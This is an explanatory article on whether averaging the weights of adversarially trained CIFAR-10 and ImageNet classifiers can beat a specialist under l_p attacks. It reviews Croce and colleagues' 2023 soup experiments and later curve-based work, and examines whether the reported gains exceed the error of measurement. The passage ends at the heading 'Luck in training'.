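# Can averaging the weights of adversarially trained models beat a specialist on the attack it was trained against?

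## What is being compared, and what counts as a win?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label such as "horse" or "truck". Someone who knows the network can often change the label by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice, which is called an adversarial perturbation. The main defence is adversarial training. At every training step, an attack algorithm looks for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed limit, and the network learns from the perturbed picture. A network trained this way resists the kind of perturbation used in training much better than other kinds.

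A model soup is a single network made by averaging the parameters, the millions of numbers that training adjusts, of several trained networks with the same design. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) made soups from adversarially trained classifiers. In a few cases, the soup withstood an attack better than the specialist, the member trained against that attack. One would expect the opposite, since averaging in a network trained for something else ought to weaken the specialist. How surprising the result is depends on what the attacker is allowed to do and how good the specialist was.

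### How large a perturbation is

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers $x$, and an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, a list of the same length whose size can be measured in several ways. For example, in a picture with four values, the perturbation $\delta = (0.3, -0.4, 0, 0)$ has an $l_\infty$ norm of 0.4 (the largest absolute entry), an $l_2$ norm of $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$ (the Euclidean length), and an $l_1$ norm of 0.7 (the sum of the absolute entries). The perturbation $(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$ has the same $l_2$ norm, but a smaller $l_\infty$ norm (0.25) and a larger $l_1$ norm (1). An attacker under an $l_\infty$ limit therefore does best to spread small changes over the whole picture, while an $l_1$ limit allows large changes to a few values.

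A threat model is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. For a norm $l_p$ and a radius $\epsilon_p$ it is

$$\Delta_p(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon_p,\; x + \delta \in [0,1]^d\},$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the picture and the second condition keeps every value between black (0) and full brightness (1). Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so $d = 3072$. Image files usually store each value as one of 256 brightness levels, which is where the 255 in the customary radii comes from.

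| Norm | Usual radius | Spread evenly over all 3,072 values | Packed into as few values as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l_\infty$ | 8/255 | every value moves by 8 levels | no value can move by more than 8 levels |
| $l_2$ | 128/255 (about 0.5) | every value moves by about 2.3 levels | one value moves by 128 levels, half its range |
| $l_1$ | 12 | every value moves by about 1 level | 12 values cross their full range, for example four pixels from black to white |

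None of these sets contains another. A perturbation that uses the whole $l_\infty$ allowance has an $l_1$ norm of about 96, eight times the $l_1$ radius, and turning a pixel from black to white changes each of its values by about 32 times the $l_\infty$ limit. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, note that researchers choose the radii to avoid containment, because if one set contained the others, robustness to several norms would reduce to robustness to one.

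The radii are conventions. The public leaderboard RobustBench adopted 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 in 2020, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found them still in use there, with 98 adversarially trained models listed for the $l_\infty$ radius and 20 for the $l_2$ radius. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain that the thresholds are meant to be small enough that a picture's true label never changes, but at 8/255 it sometimes does. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network and estimated that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original label. Perfect robustness at this radius is therefore unattainable, but this has little effect on a comparison between two networks that both score far below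 90%.

### Training against an attack, and scoring the result

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual form, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta_p(x)} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $y$ for the correct label, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's prediction gets worse. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked pictures.

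Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent. The algorithm starts somewhere inside the allowed set, computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, takes a small step that raises the loss, and moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step has left the set. After about ten steps, the training procedure updates $\theta$ on the perturbed pictures. Training against $l_2$ instead of $l_\infty$ requires changing only the allowed set and the rule for taking a step.

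Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unperturbed images. Bunzel reports an average loss of 7.6 percentage points for $l_\infty$ models on CIFAR-10, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture.

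Robust accuracy is the score that matters for the comparison. It is the share of test pictures that the network still labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the threat model:

$$R_p(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\delta \in \Delta_p(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the network with parameters } \theta \text{ labels } x_i + \delta \text{ as } y_i\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise, so a picture counts as 0 if even one allowed perturbation makes the model mislabel it. Computing this number exactly is intractable even for very small networks. Evaluators instead run an attack and count the pictures the model still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might have caused more errors. Two models are comparable only if they are tested on the same pictures with the same attack, using the same number of steps and restarts.

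"The same attack" means the same algorithm, run afresh on each model. Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows every parameter of the network under attack, and Croce and colleagues did so for RobustBench. If an experimenter computed perturbations against the specialist and reused them on the soup, the soup would probably look better only because the perturbations weren't computed against it.

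The 98 $l_\infty$ models in Bunzel's survey average 53.4% robust accuracy, and the best reaches 75.3%. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record by three points, to 74%, after training on 300 million synthetic images. One point is small compared with the spread of published models, but people have used a great deal of computing to gain it.

A specialist normally does best against the attack it was trained on. Croce and Hein trained a separate small network, a ResNet-18, from scratch against each norm. Under $l_\infty$ attacks, the $l_\infty$-trained network scored 48.1%, the $l_2$-trained one 27.3% and the $l_1$-trained one 22.1%. Under $l_1$ attacks, the $l_1$-trained network led with 59.5%, and the $l_\infty$-trained one fell to 6.3%. The gaps were smallest under $l_2$ attacks, where the $l_2$-trained network scored 68.7%, the $l_1$-trained one 64.9% and the $l_\infty$-trained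 one 59.7%. A soup that beats a specialist therefore does so by averaging in a network that is usually worse against that attack on its own.

### Mixing parameters

Given $n$ networks with parameters $\theta^1, \ldots, \theta^n$, a soup is the network with parameters

$$\theta^w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \theta^i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1.$$

The number $w_i$ is the mixing weight of network $i$. Most of the evidence concerns two networks, a base model and a descendant of it. Write $\theta_p$ for a base model, trained from random starting values against $l_p$ perturbations, and $\theta_{p \to q}$ for the same model after a short further training against $l_q$ perturbations, which practitioners call fine-tuning. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Croce and colleagues with soups, the base model trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, and each fine-tuning took 10. The soup of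 the two is

$$w\,\theta_p + (1-w)\,\theta_{p \to q} \;=\; \theta_p + (1-w)\,(\theta_{p \to q} - \theta_p).$$

The right-hand side starts from the base model and adds a fraction of the change that fine-tuning made. If a parameter is 0.8 in the base model and 1.0 after fine-tuning, a mixing weight of $w = 0.9$ gives 0.82. Any $w$ between 0 and 1 gives a soup between the two networks, which is called interpolation. With $w = 1.2$, the same parameter becomes 0.76, so the soup has moved past the base model, away from the fine-tuned one. This is called extrapolation, and it subtracts a fraction of the fine-tuning change from the base model.

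A soup takes no more compute to run than one network, while an output ensemble, which runs the members separately and averages their predictions, needs one pass per member.

Model soups were first used to raise clean accuracy, not robustness to attacks. The usual practice was to fine-tune a large pre-trained network many times with different settings and keep only the best version. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the versions' weights instead. With 72 fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a vision network pre-trained on captioned images, the plain average of all copies scored 79.97% on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, slightly below the best single copy at 80.38%. A greedy soup, which adds a copy only if accuracy on held-out pictures does not fall, reached 81.03%. The same recipe applied to 58 versions of a much larger network gave 90.94%, a record at the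 time, against 90.78% for the best single version. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, reports that companies often average several fine-tunings of one base model to get their best-performing version.

Members of a soup normally share an ancestor, because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. If the hidden units of a layer are shuffled and their connections rearranged to match, the network computes the same function with a different list of parameters. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, count $(n!)^L$ equivalent arrangements for $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units each. Two networks trained separately settle on unrelated arrangements, so averaging them might blend a unit that responds to fur with one that responds to wheels. Wortsman and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Frankle and colleagues in which two ImageNet networks were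 trained from the same starting values but on differently ordered data, and their average performed no better than chance. When the two shared the early part of their training, averaging did no harm. Fine-tuning from a common base keeps each unit in its place and usually avoids a loss barrier, which is a rise in loss on the straight line between two models.

The models in Wortsman's soups were all trained for the same objective with different settings. An adversarial soup differs only in that each member minimises a different loss, because each was trained against a different attack. The photographs and labels are the same for every member. That the average works at all is already a modest finding, and beating a specialist would be a stronger one.

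### The gain, and three levels of it

The gain of a soup under $l_q$ attacks is its robust accuracy minus that of the specialist, in percentage points and under the same attack:

$$G_q(w) = R_q(\theta^w) - R_q(\theta_{\text{specialist}}).$$

This is stricter than the "interpolation advantage" that Wortsman and colleagues used to study pairs of models, which is the soup's accuracy minus the average of its two members' accuracies. If the members score 60% and 40% and the soup scores 55%, the interpolation advantage is plus five points, but the gain is minus five. A soup that does fairly well against every norm at once can be useful, but that alone doesn't count as a gain.

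How much a positive gain means depends on the choice of specialist. For a soup of $\theta_\infty$ and $\theta_{\infty \to 2}$, the specialist under $l_2$ attacks is $\theta_{\infty \to 2}$, which was trained against $l_2$ for 10 epochs. Under $l_\infty$ attacks, the specialist is $\theta_\infty$, which was trained against $l_\infty$ for 200 epochs. The same soup can therefore be compared with a specialist that is easy to beat under one attack and one that is hard to beat under the other.

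**Level 1: the soup beats a briefly fine-tuned specialist.** This is usually the weakest claim, because short fine-tuning often leaves a network less robust than it could be. Croce and Hein took some of the strongest networks then available and fine-tuned them for three epochs. An $l_\infty$ network fine-tuned against $l_2$ reached 80.0% under $l_2$ attacks, close to the 81.7% of a network of the same architecture trained against $l_2$ from scratch. The gap was much bigger for an $l_2$ network fine-tuned against $l_\infty$, which reached 58.5% under $l_\infty$ attacks, compared with 65.6% for training from scratch. A soup could beat that fine-tuned network by seven points and still lose to the one trained from scratch. Sometimes, though, the fine-tuned specialist is harder to beat. Their ResNet-18 trained against $l_1$ and then fine-tuned against $l_2$ scored 69.8% under $l_2$ attacks, about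 a point more than the same architecture trained against $l_2$ throughout, so it is worth comparing the soup with both.

**Level 2: the soup beats the base model trained from scratch against the attack.** The base model has had a full course of training, so undertraining is a weaker explanation for the soup's win, but still a possible one. A soup of $\theta_\infty$ and $\theta_{\infty \to 2}$ uses 210 epochs of adversarial training, while $\theta_\infty$ alone uses 200. The ten extra epochs, with their own learning-rate schedule, might have improved robustness to whatever norm they targeted. The base model may also come from a mediocre recipe, in which case the soup has only made up for a fault in the training.

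**At level 3, the soup beats the best specialist obtainable with the same architecture, data and compute.** This is how people are likely to understand the claim that averaging beats specialisation. All three conditions matter. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and robustness depended on the size of the network and on the number and quality of the images. They also matched the previous record with 20% less training compute by dividing it better between network size and data, so the amount of compute does not determine the result by itself. With the architecture held constant, the specialist compared with the soup above should get 210 epochs, all against $l_\infty$, with a tuned schedule, a sensible stopping point and, if it helps, a running average of its own weights. Nobody can prove that a given specialist is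 the best obtainable, so in practice level 3 means beating the strongest recipe anyone has tried with that much compute, and a win holds until someone trains a better specialist.

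## In which experiments has a soup beaten its specialist?

Nearly all the direct evidence comes from Croce and colleagues' experiments. They found soups that beat a specialist on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but reported no such win for one pair of norms. The comparisons take up only a few paragraphs of their paper. They mainly wanted a way to adjust, with little computation, which attacks a network resists, and also noticed that some mixtures did better than either of the models being averaged. The first version of the paper, from February 2023, and the final one, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR later that year, give the same results for $l_p$ attacks.

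### The recipe

On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues used a WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers that are ten times as wide as in the basic design. They trained one base model against each of three norms for 200 epochs, then fine-tuned each model against each of the other two norms for 10 epochs, which gave them nine networks.

The fine-tuning was short, but it used a high learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. For the base models, the rate started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Fine-tuning raised it back to 0.1, a hundred times its value at the end of base training, and lowered it again over the 10 epochs. For the step from $l_1$ to $l_2$, the rate went up to 0.5. Each fine-tuned network therefore went through a second, shorter round of training, which could have changed more than the type of attack it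 resists.

They also checked each network's robustness on held-out pictures and kept the most robust version, not simply the last. This makes the specialists harder to beat, because adversarially trained networks often become less robust on new pictures late in training.

The ImageNet experiments used a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and a ViT-B16, a transformer that processes a picture as a grid of 16-by-16-pixel patches. They started only from base models trained against $l_\infty$. Full training took 300 epochs. Fine-tuning took a third of an epoch, one epoch or three epochs for the ViT-B16 and one epoch for the ResNet-50, with a tenth of the original learning rate. For the ViT-B16, an exponential running average of the parameters was also kept during training, so the specialist in those soups was already an average of parameters from different steps of its own training.

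The limits on CIFAR-10 were the usual ones. On ImageNet, with images of 224 by 224 pixels, the limits were 4/255 for $l_\infty$, 4 for $l_2$ and 255 for $l_1$. An $l_1$ limit of 255 lets an attack turn 85 of the 50,176 pixels from black to white.

Robust accuracy here is accuracy under 40 steps of AutoPGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. It was measured on all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set and on 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set. The three-model soups on CIFAR-10 were tested with a stronger attack, with 100 steps and five random restarts, but on only 1,000 images.

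### Soups of two models

Each pair of norms on CIFAR-10 gives two lines of soups. For $l_\infty$ and $l_2$, one line runs from $\theta_\infty$ to $\theta_{\infty \to 2}$ and the other from $\theta_2$ to $\theta_{2 \to \infty}$. Croce and colleagues moved the mixing weight from 0 to 1 along each line and attacked the soups under both norms.

For two of the three pairs of norms, some soups in the middle were more robust to an attack than the model trained specifically against it. The exception was $l_\infty$ with $l_1$. As described, moving from $\theta_\infty$ to $\theta_{\infty \to 1}$ steadily lowered $l_\infty$ robustness and raised $l_1$ robustness, which fits a simple trade-off in which no soup would beat the specialist at either end.

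| Norms in the soup | Approximate range of robust accuracy | Did a soup beat a specialist? |
|---|---|---|
| $l_\infty$ and $l_2$ | 35–55% under $l_\infty$, 62–72% under $l_2$ | yes |
| $l_2$ and $l_1$ | 65–72% under $l_2$, 30–60% under $l_1$ | yes |
| $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ | 30–55% under $l_\infty$, 10–60% under $l_1$ | none reported |

The ranges are rough because they are those of the axes in their plots, and they also cover a few jointly trained networks. Between $l_\infty$ and $l_1$, both scores vary widely, and an $l_1$ score near 10% means the network has almost no defence against that attack. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) saw the same conflict when they fine-tuned an $l_\infty$-trained network against $l_1$ for a single epoch. The network lost much of its $l_\infty$ robustness, even on the training images.

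Croce and colleagues call the two winning pairs "similar threat models". They do not define similarity, and three pairs are too few to test whether it explains the wins. Any property that distinguishes the $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ pair from the other two would fit the results equally well. That property might be the shape of the sets of allowed perturbations, or how much robustness the fine-tuning destroys.

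The strength of each win depends on which endpoint the soup beat. On the line from $\theta_2$ to $\theta_{2 \to 1}$, beating $\theta_2$ under $l_2$ attacks would be a level 2 win, and beating $\theta_{2 \to 1}$ under $l_1$ attacks would be a level 1 win. The paper reports both winning pairs in one sentence without distinguishing these cases. For $l_2$ with $l_1$, the wording supports a level 1 win but doesn't settle whether there was a level 2 win.

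A level 1 win may not be easy for this pair. If the WideResNet behaves like Croce and Hein's small network, $\theta_{1 \to 2}$ is about as strong as $\theta_2$ under $l_2$ attacks.

The ImageNet results are similar and are again reported without details. Croce and colleagues write that soups beat the specialists they combine "in a few cases" across the two datasets. The trade-off between $l_\infty$ and $l_2$ robustness was much milder on ImageNet. All the plotted ViT-B16 scores for this pair lie roughly between 53% and 57% under $l_\infty$ attacks and between 40% and 46% under $l_2$ attacks. When $l_1$ replaced $l_2$, the $l_\infty$ scores fell as low as about 40%.

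Longer fine-tuning also made the ViT-B16 more robust to the new attack, and the soups generally improved too. This matters for level 1 claims on ImageNet because a specialist fine-tuned against $l_2$ for a third of an epoch was still improving when its training stopped. A soup that beats it may only have beaten an undertrained model.

The paper doesn't state the size of any of the two-model gains in its text or tables, so readers can only estimate them from the plotted curves.

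### The fully trained $l_\infty$ specialist

In the most demanding comparison they published, Croce and colleagues measured the robustness of soups of the form $w\,\theta_\infty + (1-w)\,\theta_{\infty \to 2}$ to $l_\infty$ attacks. The specialist is $\theta_\infty$, which received the full course of $l_\infty$ training. The other model started from $\theta_\infty$ and was then trained against $l_2$ attacks. On both datasets, at least one soup scored higher than $\theta_\infty$.

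The best soup on CIFAR-10 had $w = 0.9$, among weights from about 0.6 to 1.1, so adding a tenth of the $l_2$ fine-tuning change to the specialist helped against $l_\infty$ attacks. On ImageNet the best weight was above 1, among weights from about 0.95 to 1.3, which means that subtracting part of that change helped instead.

Only the CIFAR-10 result fits the intuitive idea of a soup, in which the specialist gains something useful from a network with other strengths. On ImageNet, the soup moved the specialist's weights away from those of the $l_2$ network. Croce and colleagues conclude that soups should not be restricted to the region between their members, and suggest that extrapolation may amplify a network's robustness where interpolation only trades one kind for another. Their reading is reasonable, but it makes the ImageNet result weak support for the idea that *combining* two kinds of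 robustness beats specialising in one.

The change of sign is hard to explain because almost everything differed between the two experiments, including the architecture, the learning rate and the length of the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning against $l_2$ was also a different task in each, because the $l_2$ limit was larger relative to the $l_\infty$ limit on ImageNet. The largest $l_\infty$ perturbation on CIFAR-10 has an $l_2$ norm of about 1.74, and the $l_2$ limit of 0.5 is less than a third of that. On ImageNet the corresponding norm is about 6.1, and the $l_2$ limit of 4 is about two thirds of it.

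Both wins reach level 2, but the margins were probably small. The text gives no number for either. The vertical axis of the ImageNet plot runs only from 57.3% to 57.8%, so the gain cannot be much more than half a percentage point, or about 25 of the 5,000 pictures. The CIFAR-10 axis runs from 50% to 55%, but it also covers the weaker soups down to $w = 0.6$, so that range is little help in estimating the gain at $w = 0.9$.

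Neither win reaches level 3, because the paper contains no run in which $\theta_\infty$ received the same extra training and the same rise and fall of the learning rate against $l_\infty$. Croce and colleagues did fine-tune an ImageNet network further against $l_\infty$, but with smaller perturbations (1/255 and 2/255) and for a different purpose.

The specialist was also only about average for the public leaderboard. It scored somewhere between 50% and 55% under $l_\infty$ attacks, more than 20 points below the best network there. Many of the leading networks had far more data or parameters, so this gap doesn't prove that a better WideResNet-28-10 was available on the same data. It is unknown whether averaging weights would also improve on a very strong specialist.

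### Soups of three models, and joint training

With three members, Croce and colleagues varied each mixing weight in steps of 0.2. This gives 21 combinations, of which three are the members themselves, twelve are soups of two members, and only six contain all three. For $\theta_\infty$, $\theta_{\infty \to 2}$ and $\theta_{\infty \to 1}$ on CIFAR-10, a mixture had the highest $l_2$ robustness, beating $\theta_{\infty \to 2}$. They report similar observations on ImageNet for both the ResNet-50 and the ViT-B16.

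This is a level 1 win, because the $l_2$ specialist was trained against $l_2$ for only 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and one epoch on ImageNet. The paper does not report whether the winning CIFAR-10 soup would also have beaten $\theta_2$, the network trained against $l_2$ from scratch, although that network was available. The CIFAR-10 result did hold under the stronger attack with restarts, which was not used for the $l_\infty$ comparison. The win also compares the best mixture with a single fixed opponent on only 1,000 images, so one percentage point is ten images.

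They also tested how well the same soups resist all three attacks together. They measured this by union robustness, which counts a picture as correct only if the network labels it correctly under every attack. The best soup reached 42.0%, while a network they trained jointly against the three attacks with a method called MAX reached 47.2%. MAX computes a perturbation for each norm and trains on the one that causes the highest loss.

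The soup with the best union robustness contained only $\theta_\infty$ and $\theta_{\infty \to 1}$. Their norms are the one pair with no reported win over a specialist, so how well a soup works as an all-round defence is a separate matter from whether it beats a specialist. For union robustness, each model has to make up for the other's worst weakness, and both of these models have severe ones. Croce and Hein had already found that training against these two norms is enough to protect against all three.

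The soup has a five-point deficit, but it avoids joint training. Croce and colleagues fine-tuned MAX for ten epochs, the same as the soup members, but with three norms MAX needs three attacks per image, while ordinary adversarial training needs one. Anyone who has the soup's members can also shift the balance between $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ robustness by changing $w$, while a jointly trained network would need a new round of training for each balance.

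The paper repeats the comparison for pairs of norms and adds SAT, a method that takes less compute and picks one of the attacks at random for each batch of training images. MAX and SAT both did better than the soups for $l_\infty$ with $l_1$, and about as well as the soups for the other two pairs. If ten epochs of training against both $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ lead to about the same combination of scores as a soup, some of the soup's gain may come from exposure to two attacks, and averaging parameters may be only one way to get it. Knowing whether MAX or SAT also beat the specialists would settle this, but the paper doesn't report it.

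Joint training has improved since then. Jiang and Singh added a loss term that penalises differences between the network's predictions under two attacks, and reached a union robustness of up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 by fine-tuning robust networks. Even a ResNet-18, which is much smaller than the WideResNet, reached 44.6% when trained from scratch. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that is usually harder to withstand than AutoPGD alone. The networks and tests differ too much for an exact ranking, but soups of single-norm models are clearly not the strongest defence against several norms at once.

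In a separate experiment without adversarial attacks, Croce and colleagues found that the best soups beat all their members on seven altered or relabelled versions of ImageNet. However, they compared the models on the same images they had used to choose the mixing weights.

### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication between 2024 and late 2026. Such a test would linearly average the weights of networks trained against different norms and compare the soups with their own specialists. Later research on soups has focused on other questions, and later research on mixing norms combines networks in other ways.

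In an MIT thesis, *Adversarial Learned Soups*, Huang (2023) averaged adversarially trained networks to get a better balance between clean and robust accuracy. Huang also trained the mixing weights against attacks, and in some cases the resulting soup was more robust than the one found by grid search. If this carries over to soups of networks trained against different norms, the coarse grids used in the 2023 experiments may have missed the best mixtures. But the thesis compares ways of making soups, and doesn't test whether adding an $l_2$ network can improve robustness to $l_\infty$ attacks.

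Evan Shelhamer, one of the 2023 co-authors, studied soups again in *When is Model Souping Tasty?* (Ghyselincks, Mackenzie and Shelhamer, 2026). The study made more than 5,000 soups of ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. It found a trade-off between similarity and diversity among the members, and soups that gained accuracy on ordinary pictures tended to gain on shifted ones too. It measured accuracy only on these kinds of pictures, so its results don't directly show how soups compare with specialists under attack.

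The closest later experiments join two robust networks by a curve. A straight line offers only the mixtures of the two ends, and some of these may be poor. The curve bends through a third set of parameters, $\theta_c$, which the experimenter trains:

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_c + t^2\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The three coefficients add to one for every $t$, so each point on the curve is arithmetically a soup. However, the third set of weights was itself trained to make the whole curve robust. If a point on the curve beat a specialist, that would not show that averaging the two endpoint models is enough.

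Wang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, separately trained two CIFAR-10 networks for 150 epochs each, one against $l_\infty$ attacks and one against $l_2$, then connected their weights with a curve. When they trained the curve on unperturbed images, the networks along it had high loss and little robustness to either attack. When they trained it on attacked images for 50 epochs, they found networks that resisted both. The one they selected scored 48.19% under $l_\infty$ attacks, slightly less than the 49.03% of a network trained against $l_\infty$ alone for 200 epochs. A second round of the whole procedure produced 48.89%, still slightly below the specialist.

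Their $l_2$ limit was 1, twice that of Croce and colleagues, so they tested a different pair of attacks from the one that produced the win at $w = 0.9$. They also chose the point on the curve that did best against whichever of the two attacks hurt it more. Another point might have done better under $l_\infty$ alone, so the near miss is not evidence that no point on the curve beats the specialist.

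Wang, Li and Hero (2024), in *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks*, followed the soup recipe more closely, because one end of their curve was a fine-tuned copy of the other. They trained a network against $l_\infty$ and fine-tuned the copy against $l_1$ for 10 epochs. Under $l_\infty$ attacks from AutoAttack, the best single network on their curve scored 44.88%, below the 46.02% of an $l_\infty$ specialist trained for 200 epochs. The 2023 results also showed no win for $l_\infty$ with $l_1$, and the same reservation applies here about how they chose the point on the curve.

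An ensemble of five networks from the curve did beat the specialist, scoring 49.33% against the same attack, more than three points higher. The ensemble averages predictions rather than weights, so this result leaves open whether averaging weights would achieve anything similar. An ensemble of three networks shows that weak attacks can mislead. It narrowly beat the specialist under plain projected gradient descent, 49.29% to 49.03%, but lost under AutoAttack, 42.88% to 46.02%.

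In the most recent of these experiments, *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) joined an $l_1$ and an $l_\infty$ WideResNet-28-10 with a curve and used AutoAttack to test points along it on CIFAR-100. Robustness to $l_1$ was generally higher near the $l_1$ end and robustness to $l_\infty$ near the $l_\infty$ end, as a simple tradeoff would predict, but robustness to $l_2$ peaked at two points away from both ends. The three-model soups of 2023 were also most robust to $l_2$ at a mixture. However, Zhang and Wang included $l_2$ attacks when training the curve, so its peaks beat two networks that had never trained against $l_2$, not an $l_2$ specialist.

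## Are the gains larger than the error of measurement?

A soup that scores half a percentage point higher than its specialist may not be the better network. The test images may happen to suit it, or it may be the luckiest of many soups tried. The specialist may have come from a poor training run, or the attack may work less well on the soup. These possibilities matter for the 2023 results because the gains were small. On ImageNet, the gain over the fully trained $l_\infty$ specialist was about half a point at most.

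### Luck in the test pictures

Robust accuracy on $n$ test pictures is an estimate of the score that a network would get on an unlimited supply of similar pictures. If the true score is $R$, the standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}.$$

Croce and colleagues used three sizes of test set in their soup experiments, and the error grows as the test set shrinks.

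| Experiment | Test pictures | Typical robust accuracy | Standard error of one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-model soups on CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 50–70% | 0.5 points |
| Two-model soups on ImageNet, $l_\infty$ attacks | 5,000 | 57% | 0.7 points |
| Three-model soups on CIFAR-10, $l_2$ attacks | 1,000 | 70% | 1.4 points |

If the soup and the specialist each had their own 10,000 pictures, the two errors would combine into a standard error of about 0.7 points for the difference, and a half-point gain would mean very little. But both networks face the same pictures, and a picture that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Only the pictures on which they disagree affect the difference. Let $b$ be the number that only the soup gets right under attack, and $c$ the number that only the specialist gets right. Then

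$$\text{gain} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error of the gain} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

Suppose the soup and the specialist disagree on 4% of 10,000 pictures, with the soup right on 225 and the specialist right on 175. The soup's gain is 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.2 points. If the networks were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 80 tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting paired differences and their standard errors when comparing language models, and the arithmetic is the same for pictures.

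The 2023 paper doesn't report $b$ and $c$, so nobody can do this calculation for its soups without the networks. A gain of half a point would be 2.5 standard errors if the soup and the specialist disagreed on 2% of the 5,000 ImageNet pictures, but only 1.4 if they disagreed on 6%.

Experiments without attacks suggest that a soup close to one of its members rarely labels a picture differently from that member. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) mixed about a tenth of one CIFAR-10 network into another. The mixture gave a different label from the nearer network on about 120 of 10,000 pictures. On average, about 60 pictures went from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong, a gain of 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.1. Label changes are probably more common under attack, because the attacker pushes every picture towards the point where its label changes.

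The three-model win on CIFAR-10 has the weakest statistical support. If the soup and the specialist disagree on 4% of the 1,000 pictures, the standard error of the gain is 0.6 points, so the soup would need to win by about 1.3 points to be two standard errors ahead. The mixing weights of those soups varied in steps of 0.2, so the soups may well have disagreed with the specialist on more than 4% of the pictures.

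### The best of many mixing weights

Trying many soups and reporting the best one biases the measured gain upwards if the same images are used to choose the soup and to score it. If all 18 soups in the three-model grid were exactly as robust as the specialist, and each measured gain had an independent error of 0.6 points, the best-scoring soup would appear to win by more than one point on average.

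Real soups are less misleading than this because neighbouring mixtures label nearly all pictures the same way and so share most of their errors. Kiss and colleagues' data show roughly how much bias remains. They trained 100 wide ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, without attacks, and grouped them into 50 pairs. For each pair, they rearranged the hidden units of one network to match the other and tested 25 evenly spaced mixing weights. They measured the gain in clean accuracy both at a weight chosen using the training pictures and at the weight that did best on the test pictures. As controls, they repeated this without matching the units, and with a random point in place of the second network.

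| What the network is mixed with | Gain at the fixed weight | Gain at the best weight on the test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Another network, units matched | +0.181 points | +0.227 points |
| Another network, units not matched | −0.073 points | +0.056 points |
| A random point at the same distance | −0.002 points | +0.031 points |

Mixing with a random point does nothing useful, yet the search found a gain of 0.03 points. For unmatched networks, the search turned a small loss into a small gain. Part of each difference is real, since a fixed weight won't suit every pair, so the selection bias here is at most a few hundredths to about a tenth of a point. It would probably be larger under attack, because there are more disagreements. Even so, it could account for a gain of a tenth of a point on 10,000 pictures, but hardly for a gain of half a point.

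In the 2023 paper, Croce and colleagues also tested six lines of two-model soups on CIFAR-10 against two attacks each, which gave soups twelve chances to beat a specialist. After noticing a few wins, they looked more closely at the soups of $\theta_\infty$ and $\theta_{\infty \to 2}$, but they used the same CIFAR-10 test images, so this was not a fresh test.

The remedy is to choose the mixing weight on one set of images and measure the gain on another. Croce and colleagues did this in their experiments with altered versions of ImageNet. They set aside 500 images, chose a soup using between 10 and 500 others, and repeated the procedure 50 times. About 100 images were enough to find a good soup, but the soups in those experiments often differed by several points. Choosing between two soups that differ by half a point takes thousands of images. Croce and colleagues report no such split for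 the $l_p$ attacks.

In one experiment, Kiss and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 test set, chose the weight on one part and measured accuracy on the other. The mixture scored 95.16%, against 94.95% for the first network alone. This shows that a gain of 0.2 points can be real, although the result covers only clean accuracy and is an average over many pairs.

### Luck in training

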